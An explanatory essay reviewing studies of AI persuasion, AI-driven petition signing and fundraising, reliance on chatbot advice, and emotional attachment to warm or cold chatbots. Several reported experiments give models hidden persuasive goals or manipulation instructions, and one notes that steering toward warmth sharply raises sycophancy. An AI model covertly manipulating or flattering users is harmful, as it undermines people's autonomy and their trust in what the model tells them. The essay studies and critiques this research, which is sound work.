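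The net effect of an AI conversation depends on what it replaces. Suppose a campaign employs canvassers to chat with voters by text. Under the study's conditions, replacing them with AI would raise the average effect from 6.9 points to 12.8, a gain of 5.9. If the campaign would otherwise have contacted nobody, the gain would be the full 12.8 points. If the AI conversation replaced one with a persuasive friend, the net effect could be negative. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, and for whom. A randomised trial cannot measure this, because the researchers decide who talks to whom.

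The study's limits also narrow the claim that AI could replace human persuaders. All the conversations were in text, and the researchers say people may do better (or worse) face to face, where rapport and standing count for more. They also cite research, however, in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, so AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. The participants had opted in to paid surveys, and outside that setting few people give a stranger 14 minutes of attention for a political argument. AI's leads were measured right after the conversations, and the effects of both human and AI persuaders had faded substantially when the researchers checked months later.

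The experiment's rules may have held the humans back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. Campaign workers can paste in prepared paragraphs. Since speed and length explain so much of AI's lead, a debater with good prepared answers to paste might have come closer to matching AI than any in the study did.

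Texting voters is one job in which AI could already be replacing people. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a growing number of American campaigns used it for this before the November midterms, including that of a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI". It is hard to establish how many campaigns do this, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). In almost all cases a person still writes the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies.

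Few of the voters whom campaign chatbots text end up in a conversation. A partner at one firm told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to ten or more texts, or 0.5–2% of everyone contacted. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group aligned with the Democrats used a chatbot to message more than a million voters, and Deseret News (2026) reports that just over 10,000 conversations followed, or about 1%. These reports do not show whether volunteers would otherwise have held those conversations. The head of the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot sells it as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", which suggests that it replaces human volunteers. The partner at the other firm says that campaigns have never listened to voters on this scale before. If so, many of the conversations are ones that no human canvasser would have had.

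## Changing opinions and changing actions

Almost all the effects described so far are changes in ratings, and research on behaviour gives some reason to doubt that people act on such changes. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses on behaviours ranging from recycling to condom use, and found that attempts to change people's knowledge or general attitudes had negligible effects on what they did. For example, information about vaccination left the odds of getting vaccinated almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no effect). Attitudes do correlate with behaviour, but this may be partly because people adjust the opinions they report to fit what they already do. An opinion about a specific act, such as driving a car, also predicts behaviour better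 than a general opinion, such as one about cars, and most of the policy ratings in the persuasion trials are closer to general opinions.

### Real petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured opinions and actions in the same conversations to compare them directly. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute. They ran one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026, collecting a total of 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults on Prolific.

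Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. Some then talked for about seven minutes with a commercial model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim, while a control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards everyone repeated the ratings and had the chance to sign. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened the petition's website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the button.

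| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation instead of elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donating part of one's own bonus | +4.9% of the bonus (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

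The researchers changed the instructions, most of the models and two of the petitions between the experiments, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't mean that AI became more persuasive over the winter. In both experiments, though, a short conversation led many people to do something they would not otherwise have done that day.

### Did the same conversations change both?

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in September and 0.18 in March, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

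These correlations compare experimental conditions, not individuals. In September there were 15 conditions, one for each combination of five models and three types of instruction. The roughly 430 people in one condition, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to give information about the petition, together give one point on a graph of the average effect on support against the effect on signing. The March graph has eight points, one for each persuasion strategy. The correlation between conditions could be zero even if, within every condition, people who strongly support a petition were far more likely to sign it than people who oppose it.

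So few points cannot say much. For a correlation *r* across *k* points, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

tanh(artanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*k* − 3))

This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for September and −0.60 to 0.79 for March. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 points would detect it only about half the time, and one with eight points less than a quarter of the time. Sampling error in each point also pulls the correlation towards zero. The paper's test for differences between the eight strategies suggests that nearly a third of the variation in their effects on signing was noise. If all the conditions had nearly the same effect on signing, no other measure could correlate strongly with that effect.

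The graphs can still show a very strong relationship. Across the same 15 conditions, how much participants said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. If opinions and signing had been linked as strongly as learning and opinions, this would probably have shown up in September, but a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed.

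Comparing the instructions directly is more informative, because each comparison uses thousands of people. In September, instructions to give information about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, while instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised it by 0.07. They raised signing by about 12 and 13 points, respectively. In March, information was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing the least of the eight, by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others.

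An earlier review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), examined 317 studies that compared two versions of a message, and found that the versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, although its main finding is closer to the opposite. This finding may be compatible with the newer result, because the older studies varied features such as whether a message told a story, whereas some of the March instructions aimed to secure an action by means other than changing anyone's mind. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), a review of 1,149 studies, also found that differences between messages are usually small, and that the version that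 was more persuasive on average was not reliably more persuasive in the next comparison. Any two rankings of messages are therefore likely to disagree somewhat, even when both are based on opinions.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

The other strategies in March came from research on how to get people to act. In one, the model helped participants plan when and how they would sign, which raised signing by 21.2 points. In another, the model led them through small verbal commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge (20.6 points). Others used emotion, anticipated regret, the participant's image of themselves as someone who acts on their values, or evidence that individual actions make a difference. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all of these, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

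When Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by their initial views, the effects on opinions were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on actions among people who did. Information is useful to someone who is undecided or disagrees, while someone who already wants to protect trees may need a reason to act now. The analysis was exploratory, and the comparison was not randomised because people cannot be randomly assigned their initial views. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but a check by the researchers suggested that this did not explain the pattern.

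The size of the effects also suggests that many people signed without changing their minds. In March, the conversations raised support for the petitions by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve and everyone above a certain level signs, raising everybody's support by that much would take at most 6% of people past the signing level. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, more than three times as much. Opinion change could explain more of the signatures if the people whose support rose most had started just below it, but mobilisation seems the simpler explanation.

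Conversations can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by changes in opinion or in action. For example, in a group of 50 supporters of a petition, who rate it 6 out of 7, and 50 opponents, who rate it 2, one chatbot might move every opponent to 3 but get no signatures. Another might get ten supporters to sign but change no ratings. The first would raise average support by half a point, and the second would raise signing by ten percentage points. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025), a chapter on campaign design, makes a related argument: where an audience's existing beliefs conflict with a message, strategies that address beliefs may work better than strategies aimed at behaviour.

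### Raising money for Save the Children

In their last experiment comparing AI with expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how well each could raise money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This strategy had worked in the petition experiments, though it was not among the top three for getting people to sign.

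The 2,888 participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with the AI, or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6%, or about 7p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 percentage points, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

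The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the AI's lead over them because, unlike the lead, it depends on the control group, which had only 341 people. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Part of the AI's lead came from more people donating (6.0 percentage points more than with canvassers) and part from larger gifts. Donors who had talked with the AI gave an average of 12.9% more of the bonus than donors who had talked with a canvasser, though the two groups may have differed, since the AI also affected who gave.

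The AI had also beaten canvassers from a fundraising firm at changing opinions, with different instructions. An opinion test would therefore have correctly predicted which side would raise more money here, although in the petition experiments such tests were a poor guide to choosing between strategies.

The canvassers were familiar with the cause but not with the medium. As before, participants did not know whether their partner was human. Whether people know this may also matter outside the experiment. According to YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 59% of British adults oppose charities using AI to personalise appeals for donations. People who say this in a survey might still donate after a good conversation, but some might refuse to have one.

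### Cheap actions

Signing a petition takes little more than sharing an email address and putting up with some unwanted messages. In the fundraising experiment, participants could give away at most £1, from a bonus they had only just been offered. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of £36.50 each. The researchers could no longer detect the AI's effect on donations when they offered people another £1 several months later.

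The clicking task in the first petition experiment was the only outcome that required sustained effort, and it produced the weakest result. The extra 2.3 clicks raised about 7p per person, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. One dull task is not enough to show that the effects disappear as actions become more demanding, but the experiments also provide no evidence that a ten-minute chat can get someone to volunteer every weekend or change their vote.

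The setting also made the actions unusually easy, because participants were being paid to be there and could sign the petition immediately after the conversation. Albarracín and colleagues found that making a behaviour easier was one of the most effective ways to encourage it. Easy access alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups, since both had it, but a chatbot might achieve much less if people had to find the petition themselves the next day.

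Actions that take little effort or money can still matter. Charities raise a lot of money in small donations, and an organisation that collects an email address can ask for something bigger later. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the experiments they reviewed varied widely, and none tested quite the same kind of conversation.

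### What an opinion score would miss

Google DeepMind has measured changes in both beliefs and actions in three areas of life. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given a hidden goal, and others read cards that argued for one side. The table compares the AI conversations with the cards.

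| Area | Beliefs | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | changed more often | more people willing to sign a petition | no clear difference in donations |
| Finance | changed more often | no clear difference in requests for financial advice | more people invested their bonus |
| Health | reversed more often, but only when the model had instructions to manipulate | no clear difference in requests for health advice | no clear difference in paying for a supplement |

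The charities, investment funds and supplements were all invented, so these actions were even further from ordinary life than signing a real petition. The control group also received one-sided arguments, so the comparison was stricter than one with a chat about recycling. Still, a change in beliefs did not reliably predict which actions would change. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than those from other countries to commit to an action, although their existing beliefs were less likely to grow stronger.

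In the second petition experiment, each of the eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, and the largest effect was only about one and a half times the smallest. Their effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. If a regulator scored AI systems by how far they move opinions and treated a low score as a sign of safety, the strategy with the smallest effect on support would look almost harmless. The score would also exaggerate how much the strategies differ in their effect on signing.

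The same problem could affect rankings of models. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which put Claude first, measured opinions on two policies. A model may do well on such a test without being the best at getting supporters to act. The petition experiments are a reason not to assume that the ranking would hold for actions, but they don't show that it would change, because they had too few conditions to settle how closely changes in opinion and action are related.

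Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts is also an unreliable way to judge how much a model changes people's beliefs or actions. Akbulut and colleagues found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies about public policy when they instructed the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions were about equally successful at changing beliefs and actions on policy.

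Measuring petition signatures instead of opinion ratings would create a similar problem, because signing a petition may not reliably predict whether someone will vote or get vaccinated. A test has to measure something close to the behaviour that causes concern, in the people most likely to do it. For example, a small average change of opinion among the general public would not show that a chatbot is unlikely to push existing sympathisers of a violent group into action.

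## Reliance and emotional dependence

In the petition and donation experiments, a chatbot tried to get people to do something. People who talk to a chatbot about their own lives usually want advice or company, and the institute has run separate trials on each. Researchers use terms such as reliance, attachment and dependence loosely, sometimes for the same thing, so it helps to separate four kinds of behaviour. A man who asks a chatbot about his bad back every evening can serve as an example.

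He follows its advice if he does the stretches it suggests. To tell whether the advice made a difference, researchers need to know what he did and what he would have done without it.

Someone who asks an AI for stretches relies on it too much if he would do any it suggested, including ones that a physiotherapist would warn him against. The way to test for this is to give people some bad advice and count how many accept it, since a high rate of following good advice is no evidence of over-reliance.

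A user is attached to a chatbot if he misses the conversations when the app is down. Researchers can test this by ending his access and seeing whether he minds. Attachment may be harmless, as it usually is when people miss a radio programme that has ended.

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if he still wants the conversations when he enjoys them less or they do him no good. Emotional dependence takes the longest to test because researchers have to track his enjoyment, desire to continue and wellbeing over weeks, preferably with a period without the chatbot for comparison.

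Overreliance is easiest to identify when an answer can be wrong and the user should have rejected it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that emotional support has no equivalent test. They define emotional overreliance as use that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and they record harm separately. In 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, they found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%. Counting all such behaviour as harm would have made harm look six times as common, although transcripts can miss harm that happens elsewhere in a person's life.

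### Three in four said they followed the advice

In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran the institute's trial of advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They recruited 2,302 British adults through Prolific, a sample that broadly matched the census. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The chatbot came in eight versions, which differed in how much the instructions stressed safety, how specific the advice was, and whether the model could see the participant's answers. The control group, about one person in nine, talked with GPT-4o about a hobby instead.

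Two to three weeks later, 95% of the participants returned for a second survey. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The difference was 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22).

The control group talked to a hobby chatbot that had no instructions to give advice. It gave some anyway, in roughly two of every five replies, and more than half of the people who talked to it said they had acted on the advice. Many people evidently say yes to this question whatever the subject, so the 75.6% figure alone doesn't measure how much power AI has over personal decisions.

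Discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby raised the share of people who reported following advice by 16 points, but this is not the share whose behaviour the AI changed. Suppose 60% of people with a bad back would see a doctor anyway, and 70% do so after a chatbot suggests it. All 70% can truthfully say they followed the advice, but the chatbot changed the behaviour of only 10%. The control group does not solve this problem, because its members received different advice, and trying a new recipe is easier than asking a manager for shorter hours. To measure the change, researchers would have to ask everyone about the same action, including people who had not received the suggestion from a chatbot.

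Luettgau and colleagues also warn that self-reports can be wrong, because participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that seemed more desirable. A yes also does not show how much of the advice a person followed. People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. They may have followed through, or they may have wanted to appear consistent. Those who reported following advice also rated it about a point more helpful on a five-point scale, and this gap was just as large in the hobby group. Some people may tend to give positive answers to several questions in a row.

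The most alarming claim in the paper is that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. An AI rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and more than 60% of people reported following it even when the stakes were high. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% reported following the advice. But following serious advice as often as trivial advice is a mistake only if the serious advice is less reliable. A filter in the trial replaced any reply it flagged as harmful, and the researchers estimate that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages would have been potentially harmful without it. Participants therefore had very little bad advice to reject, so we cannot tell from the trial whether they would have rejected it.

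Giving the model personal information raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but a chatbot with access to months of conversations would have far more information about its user than this one did.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over talking about hobbies. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition, including the hobby group, developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety during the study, so these cases are not evidence that the advice did harm. The trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better or worse than none, because everyone in it talked with an AI.

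### Accepting impossible suggestions

A trial at Google DeepMind came closer to testing overreliance. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. On the last day, participants had to provide alternative uses for a household item, with suggestions from an AI. Some of the suggestions were impossible. The researchers told participants that their bonus depended partly on providing plausible ones, so accepting an impossible suggestion appeared to cost them money. (Everyone who finished received the full bonus.)

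The trial compared a chatbot without memory to two personalised versions, one given summaries of earlier conversations and the other given a profile based on a survey. People who had used the personalised versions accepted 0.12 and 0.17 more impossible suggestions on average, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that personalisation does not make people much less critical. But participants did the task only once, after five days with a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether those five days had made them less critical. In all three groups, people reported feeling closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice as the sessions went on.

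### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

The institute's main evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship, as a drug trial varies a dose.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it chooses the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples that each paired a reply seeking a personal bond with one keeping its distance. From these they calculated a list of numbers called a steering vector, which makes the friendlier kind of reply more likely when added to the model's own numbers and less likely when subtracted. If *h* stands for the numbers at one layer of the model and *v* for the steering vector, the change is:

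new *h* = *h* + *λ* × *v*

The multiplier *λ* sets the dose of steering. At 1, the chatbot is warm and personal, expresses emotions and claims to have had experiences of its own. At 0 it is the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Written instructions could produce similar characters, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

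The vector also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its rate on a standard test rose from 36.9% at *λ* = −1.5 to 88.6% at *λ* = 1.5, a slightly wider range of *λ* than the trials used. Some of the warm chatbots' effects may therefore come from their agreeing with people. Agreement may also have social effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people assigned a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, apparently because the AI came closer to matching other people at making them feel understood.

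In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the steered model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 were taking part at the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses of steering, a subject (emotional and personal matters, or British policy), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate study gave 1,506 people a single conversation and contacted them again a month later.

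Most of the results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones. This comparison leaves out the ordinary model, and no group went without AI, so a six-point difference could mean that warmth raised a rating by six points, that coldness lowered it by six, or that both contributed.

### Liking, wanting and saying goodbye

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for AI company in future all peaked at the moderately warm setting, *λ* = 0.5, and were lower with the warmest chatbot. People may be put off when a machine claims too much feeling. The position of the peak is approximate because the study tested only five settings. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to *λ* = 0.28, which would put ordinary chatbots fairly close to the peak. That estimate relies on an AI's ratings of replies from 100 models.

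The researchers distinguish "liking" a chatbot from "wanting" it. The distinction comes from addiction research, where people can crave something they no longer enjoy. The researchers measured liking after every conversation. In the first session, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold chatbots, and liking for the warm ones declined only a little.

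To measure wanting, participants rated one statement every Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots. It also rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots, but the rise came from the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants were due to talk to the AI again on Monday, but on the fourth they were losing it for good, along with a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. The increase shows attachment, since people minded the ending, but it is weak evidence that wanting had built up week by week.

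What people expected to do afterwards is a better sign of wanting. At the end of the month, participants who had used a warm chatbot rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than those who had used a cold one, after adjustment for their initial answers. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. Both comparisons were randomised, but nobody checked whether participants later sought AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A four-week trial cannot show whether this demand reinforces itself over years.

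The paper also reports a "reliance" score, which was 8.6 points higher for emotional conversations. The score combines two statements, one about acting on the AI's information or advice and one about wishing to talk to it between sessions. Someone could therefore score highly by acting on useful advice, even if they never wished to talk to the AI between sessions.

To measure behavior as well as ratings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left at once (65.6 points compared with 35.9). Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm chatbot but also fairly common with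 the coldest one, and the warm and cold groups did not differ reliably on average.

Saying goodbye may just be polite, so Kirk and colleagues compared the rate after a month with the rate after a single conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month, which they describe as people being twice as likely to do it. But if 44% said goodbye after a month, then about 28% did after one conversation, so people were roughly 1.6 times as likely to do it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may like chatbots more, or have more free time, than people who sign up for one conversation. The higher rate fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure, but such differences could also explain it.

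### How many people would look dependent by chance?

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individuals. They estimated how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month, then grouped people by whether each measure rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what the paper calls signals of "dependency formation". This alone does not show that nearly a quarter of ordinary people would become dependent on a chatbot within a month.

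But ratings vary from day to day for all sorts of reasons, and a person whose feelings never changed would still have trends that tilted slightly up or down. If both trends tilted at random, like two tossed coins, 25% of people would fall into each cell of the table. We can make a better estimate from the table's own totals. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants, and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two trends were unrelated, the share of people with both would be:

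0.682 × 0.411 = 0.280

So 28% of participants would match the profile by chance, and only 23% did. Liking and wanting tended to move together, which is the opposite of what we would expect if many people were coming to want the AI more as they enjoyed it less. Some of the 23% may really have been becoming dependent. The direction of a trend can't identify them, because someone whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as someone whose liking fell by 40. (The researchers ran further checks on the size of the trends, but the 23% depends only on direction.)

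Comparing randomly assigned groups is more informative, since noise should affect them all in much the same way. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, which in medicine is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer a given harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

The profile was 4.3 percentage points more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones, or one extra case for every 23 people. It was 9.1 points more common with emotional conversations with a warm chatbot than with political conversations with a cold one, or one extra case for every 11 people. The first result is borderline, since its p-value implies an interval from about 0 to 9 points, or from no extra cases to about one in every 12 people. The second is firmer, with an interval of roughly 3 to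 15 points.

Even the firmer result counts people with one falling trend and one rising trend, not people who came to harm. The average ratings already made a difference between the warm and cold groups likely. Liking fell on average for the warm chatbots, which had started higher and had more room to fall, and rose for the cold ones. So more people in the warm groups were bound to have a falling trend in liking, whether or not anyone was becoming dependent.

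### No health benefit, compared with what?

Dependence can also mean wanting something that brings no benefit, so the health results matter. People felt slightly better (2.5 points out of 100) right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05), loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed policy.

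People who discussed policy for a month ended up in better emotional health than people who had a single conversation, but people who discussed emotional matters for a month did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may therefore be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. The comparison is again between the two studies, so it has the same weakness as the goodbye result. The randomised results show that a warm chatbot is no better for health than a cold one, but they cannot show that four weeks with either is no better than four weeks without a chatbot.

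A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, without such a comparison group, holidays or the season might explain both changes.

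They also found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign this extra time. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day but ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28 between individuals. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month might both talk to the chatbot more and end up lonelier.

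Even the randomised comparisons need careful interpretation. Text users ended up more dependent than voice users who spent the same time with the chatbot. But people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for a voice user but high for a text user, so comparing people with equal use compares keen text users with average voice users. This could produce some of the difference in dependence.

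Fang and colleagues also found less emotional dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones, while in the institute's trial emotional conversations increased the wish for AI companionship. The results may be compatible, because the institute compared emotional topics with policy debates, and Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with whatever people wanted to discuss. The two teams also defined dependence differently. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, which is closer to attachment in the sense used here. Scores on this measure were low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

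In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and people reported more in-person contact with others. The longer break had no detectable effect on their emotional state or on wider measures of wellbeing.

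Attachment probably does not explain this result, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A chatbot may therefore reduce contact between people because it is quicker to ask, even if nobody wants its company.

The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported what they thought a break from AI ought to do. All of them had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people who would have found it hardest. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but by then only 66% of the short-break group were still answering, compared with 76% of the long-break group. If lonelier people in one group were more likely to drop out, the comparison would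 be biased.

### Twelve months with Character.AI

People who choose a companion app may differ from those who agree to use a chatbot for a study. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, twice, about 12 months apart. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively or more for companionship, or who confided in them more, spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

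The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI companions displace human company. But they did not assign anyone to use the app, and they measured time with other people only in the second survey. Losing touch with friends could equally lead someone to talk more with a chatbot. The associations are also weak. Each standard deviation of heavier use was associated, through less human contact, with wellbeing an estimated 0.02 standard deviations lower. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use.

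Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Most of the others had left Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. People who started with higher wellbeing or more intensive chatbot use were less likely to return, while single people were more likely to. The second survey could therefore easily have missed heavy users who were doing well.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific. The correction works best if such a predictor affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to wellbeing. That is doubtful here, because people who complete many online surveys may also spend more time alone. No adjustment can recover what happened to the 743 people who did not return.

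A quarter of those who did return had stopped using the chatbots. This shows that regular use of a companion app often ends without intervention, though some of the remaining users may be dependent.

### Overreliance in critical work

The AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team prioritizes systemic overreliance, which has little to do with companionship. The institute describes it as many users or infrastructure companies relying on AI excessively and starting to act on incorrect outputs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of human operators in critical national infrastructure.

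None of the trials described here tested such an operator. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful advice, and the impossible suggestions in the DeepMind trial concerned household items. A grid engineer has training and legal duties that a survey participant lacks, and might reject wrong answers far more often. But Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on AI more when its work takes a lot of effort to check, as it probably often does in a control room.

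Rare errors are also hard to study. If an AI system is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, an experiment would need a huge number of outputs to see how operators react to its errors. Researchers can plant an error in every tenth output instead, but operators who keep finding mistakes will stay alert. The experiment may underestimate how often they miss errors when the system is almost always right.

Even a perfect measurement of individual operators would leave out part of the danger. Suppose operators at ten electricity companies each miss 5% of the wrong outputs they see. If the companies use different AI systems, the errors will mostly come at different times, and one company can help another. If all ten use the same system, they may receive the same wrong output at once. Operators miss 5% of wrong outputs in both cases, so predicting a blackout would also require knowing how many companies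 use the same system and what backup they have when it fails.

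## Exposure: from assigned conversations to ordinary use

A grid operator has to look at what the AI produces, because that is part of the job. Nobody has to discuss pensions with a chatbot. In the persuasion trials, researchers arranged the conversations and paid people to have them, and some critics think this makes AI look more influential than it is in ordinary life. Their argument has three premises:

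1. The trials measure persuasion under captive attention: participants listen to the chatbot because researchers pay them to take part and assign them the conversation.
2. Outside trials, people seldom choose a long conversation with an AI that is trying to change their political views.
3. What they do instead, whether they avoid the subject or touch on it while asking about something else, changes their views much less.

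It follows that persuasive AI has a smaller average effect on ordinary users than on trial participants. One can make this argument while accepting every number from the trials.

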